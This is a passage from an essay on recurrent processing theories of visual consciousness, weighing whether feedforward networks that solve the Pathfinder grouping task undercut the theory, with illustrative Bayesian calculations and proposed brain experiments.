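None of these findings depends on what an artificial network can do. ResNet-152's success on Pathfinder doesn't change the finding that masking removes the late response in a monkey's V1. Someone who believes the theory only because recurrent signals are present when a stimulus is seen and absent when it isn't has no new reason to doubt it.

The solver does weaken the explanatory argument. In most of these experiments, the late signals are signs of grouping, because researchers identify them by comparing figure with ground. They would therefore correlate with seeing the figure, whether experience depended on the loops or on the organisation that the loops produce. If only loops could organise a scene, there would be little reason to separate the loops from the organisation. But if a network without loops can group, loops are one way to produce an organised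 percept, and the unity of the percept is no longer evidence specifically for recurrence.

Recurrence may still provide a more limited explanation of why human percepts are organised. Kirchberger and colleagues' results suggest that mice, at least, do rely on feedback, and this evidence from brains matters much more for a claim about people than a network's score does.

Many researchers never assumed that complex processing needs recurrence, so another impressive feedforward network doesn't surprise them. *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* cites deep artificial networks as proof that purely feedforward processing can be very complex, and adds that theorists commonly agree that such processing is non-conscious. This agreement isn't independent support for the theory, though, because it largely reflects the theories they already hold.

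How much probability T should lose depends on how much of its support came from the explanatory argument. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose someone gives T a probability of 0.35 if grouping needs recurrence and 0.20 if it doesn't. She starts out 80% confident that grouping needs recurrence, so her probability for T is:

0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.32

She then learns about feedforward solvers, and her confidence that grouping needs recurrence falls to 20%. Her new probability for T is:

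0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.23

T has lost a little over a quarter of its probability. However well the networks do, their success can't lower that probability below 0.20, because she thinks T is that likely on all the other evidence, including the correlations. If she had never found the explanatory argument persuasive, she would have used the same number in both cases, and the networks' success would not have changed the probability of T.

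How far her confidence should fall also depends on what "needs" means. If it means that no possible system can group without recurrence, one genuine counterexample should bring her confidence almost to zero. She might stop at 20% because she isn't sure that the network really groups or that it is free of recurrence. If it means that human brains can't group without recurrence, her confidence should hardly change.

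### A brain result that would matter more

The theory would face a much greater threat if a person still grouped visual elements normally and reported seeing while researchers blocked the recurrent signals in her visual areas. They would have to stop feedback and horizontal signals there but leave the forward pass intact, then ask her to trace curves, find textured squares and describe what she saw. The table gives the possible results, assuming that her reports are trustworthy.

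| Grouping with recurrence blocked | Does she report seeing? | What the result would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Counts strongly against T and is what F predicts |
| Normal | No | Supports T and counts against F |
| Lost | Yes, but she describes a disorganised scene | Counts against both T and F |
| Lost | No | Fits both T and F |

Most existing results resemble the last row. A mask, for example, removes the late signals, the figure and the experience together. Such results support the theory, but they don't show whether experience depends on the loops or on the organisation. Results like those in the first two rows would separate T from F. No Pathfinder score can do this, because nobody has an independent way to find out whether the network sees.

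The same invented starting point shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the probability of T is 0.32 before the experiment, and the result is normal grouping with normal reports of seeing. If T is true, this result has a probability of only 0.02, since it would require the researchers to have missed some loops or the person to be wrong about her experience. If T is false, it has a probability of 0.20, because her brain might still need loops to group. The probability of T then falls to about 0.045:

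(0.32 × 0.02) ÷ (0.32 × 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.20) ≈ 0.045

Researchers can't yet do this experiment in people. Magnetic pulses disturb forward and recurrent signals in the same tissue, and a drug that weakened feedback would affect many other processes. In animals, researchers could use optogenetics to silence the fibres that carry feedback to V1 without silencing all of V1. They would still have to record from the visual areas to check that no loops remained active, and they would learn more about grouping than about experience from the animal's choices.

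A less demanding test needs no blocking. Researchers could show textured figures close to the limit of visibility to patients who have electrodes in their visual cortex for medical reasons. If patients repeatedly described a figure correctly and confidently on trials without a late figure-ground signal, Lamme's supporters would have to find recurrent processing of the figure elsewhere in the visual system or give up the claim that seeing requires it.
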